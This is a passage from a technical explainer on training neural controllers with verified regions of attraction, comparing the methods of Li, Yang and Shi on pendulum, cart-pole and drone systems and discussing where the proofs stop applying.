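where a and p are positive constants and tanh squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the trajectory settles quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. W therefore reaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. To avoid simulating each trajectory to the end, Li and colleagues simulate a short stretch and use the network's current estimate of W for the rest, much as Q-learning does with future rewards.

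They use PGD to collect training states both well inside the estimated region and where W is close to 1. Random sampling would find few states inside the region, since the final region for the pole on a cart fills less than 1 per cent of its box. The box grows to include the farthest states that successful trajectories pass through. The second stage searches for violations and trains on them.

Training on violations alone failed every test on the pole on a cart and the six-coordinate drone, even with a growing box. On both systems, controllers from the first stage alone passed every test on simulated trajectories, but PGD always found violations. W can rise briefly on a trajectory that still settles, so a controller can work even when W doesn't prove that it does. With both stages, every run passed the PGD test on both systems, and every run on the pole was formally verified.

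Li and colleagues ran their method and the earlier ones five times each. The table gives the average region sizes and the strongest check that the regions from their own method passed in full.

| System | Coordinates | Yang | Shi | Li | Check on Li's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 70.6 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Path following, wide steering | 2 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 122 | Proof |
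| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Aircraft | 6 | – | 49.9 | 19,100 | PGD |
| Drone | 6 | 2.33 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | PGD |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories |

Part of the gain comes from the growing box. Shi and colleagues used a pendulum box with an area of 576, so their method could not have certified a region of 2,947. CT-BaB is also less reliable than its best results suggest. In the reruns, it succeeded in only one of five runs on the pole and two of five on a pendulum with a weak motor.

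The evidence is weakest for the largest regions. For the 12-coordinate drone, more than a million sampled trajectories all settled, but longer PGD runs often still found violations. For the six-coordinate drone, Li and colleagues proved only that the system cannot leave the smaller set where W ≤ 0.2. They proved this by checking a very thin band just outside that set, which took 58 hours.

Proofs in continuous time involve products of gradients and velocities, which are hard to bound tightly. The proof for the pole on a cart took 21 hours. For the two-coordinate systems, though, α,β-CROWN took about four seconds or less, which was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a constraint solver common in earlier work.

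### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the model's equations. The discrete-time systems advance in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds with fixed masses and lengths, so the proof doesn't cover a heavier drone or the motion between steps. For systems with only partial state measurements, Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty about the starting conditions but no later disturbances.

The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to add bounded disturbances such as wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to W in one step, W stays within ρ as long as (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ, or ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance may add up to 0.1 per step. The verifier has to split the range of disturbances as well as the states. The proof shows only that the system stays in the region while the disturbances continue.

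A proof also fails if x* is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues found this error in Chang and colleagues' code for a vehicle following a curved path. The controller had to output zero on the path, but the vehicle needs to steer to stay on it.

Even with a correct equilibrium, the states next to it are hard to verify, because W and its decrease both approach zero there. In the one-coordinate example, on the sub-box from 0 to h, W(F(x)) can be as large as about h²/4 and 0.9·W(x) as small as 0, so the interval bound on the difference is positive however small h is. Researchers often leave a small core around x* out of the verification. Wu and colleagues require W to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step outside the core, which guarantees that the state reaches the core within about W(x)/ζ steps. They also prove that the state stays close afterwards if the core is small enough and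 the controller's output at x* is nearly right.

Li and colleagues choose a core of the form W ≤ c₁, so that the same proof shows trajectories enter it and never leave. In their formally verified systems, the core takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the region. The proof doesn't show that the state then settles at x*.

Dimension is the main practical limit. Dividing each coordinate into ten parts gives 100 sub-boxes for two coordinates, 100 million for eight and a trillion for 12. Adaptive splitting needs far fewer in easy places, but α,β-CROWN still examined 2.7 billion sub-boxes for Shi and colleagues' lidar drone, compared with 12 for their pendulum with a strong motor. The networks were tiny, with eight units in each hidden layer of the controller, and W was a quadratic function instead of a network for the systems with four or more coordinates. For larger systems, Shi and colleagues suggest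 splitting the ranges of hidden units as well as inputs during training.
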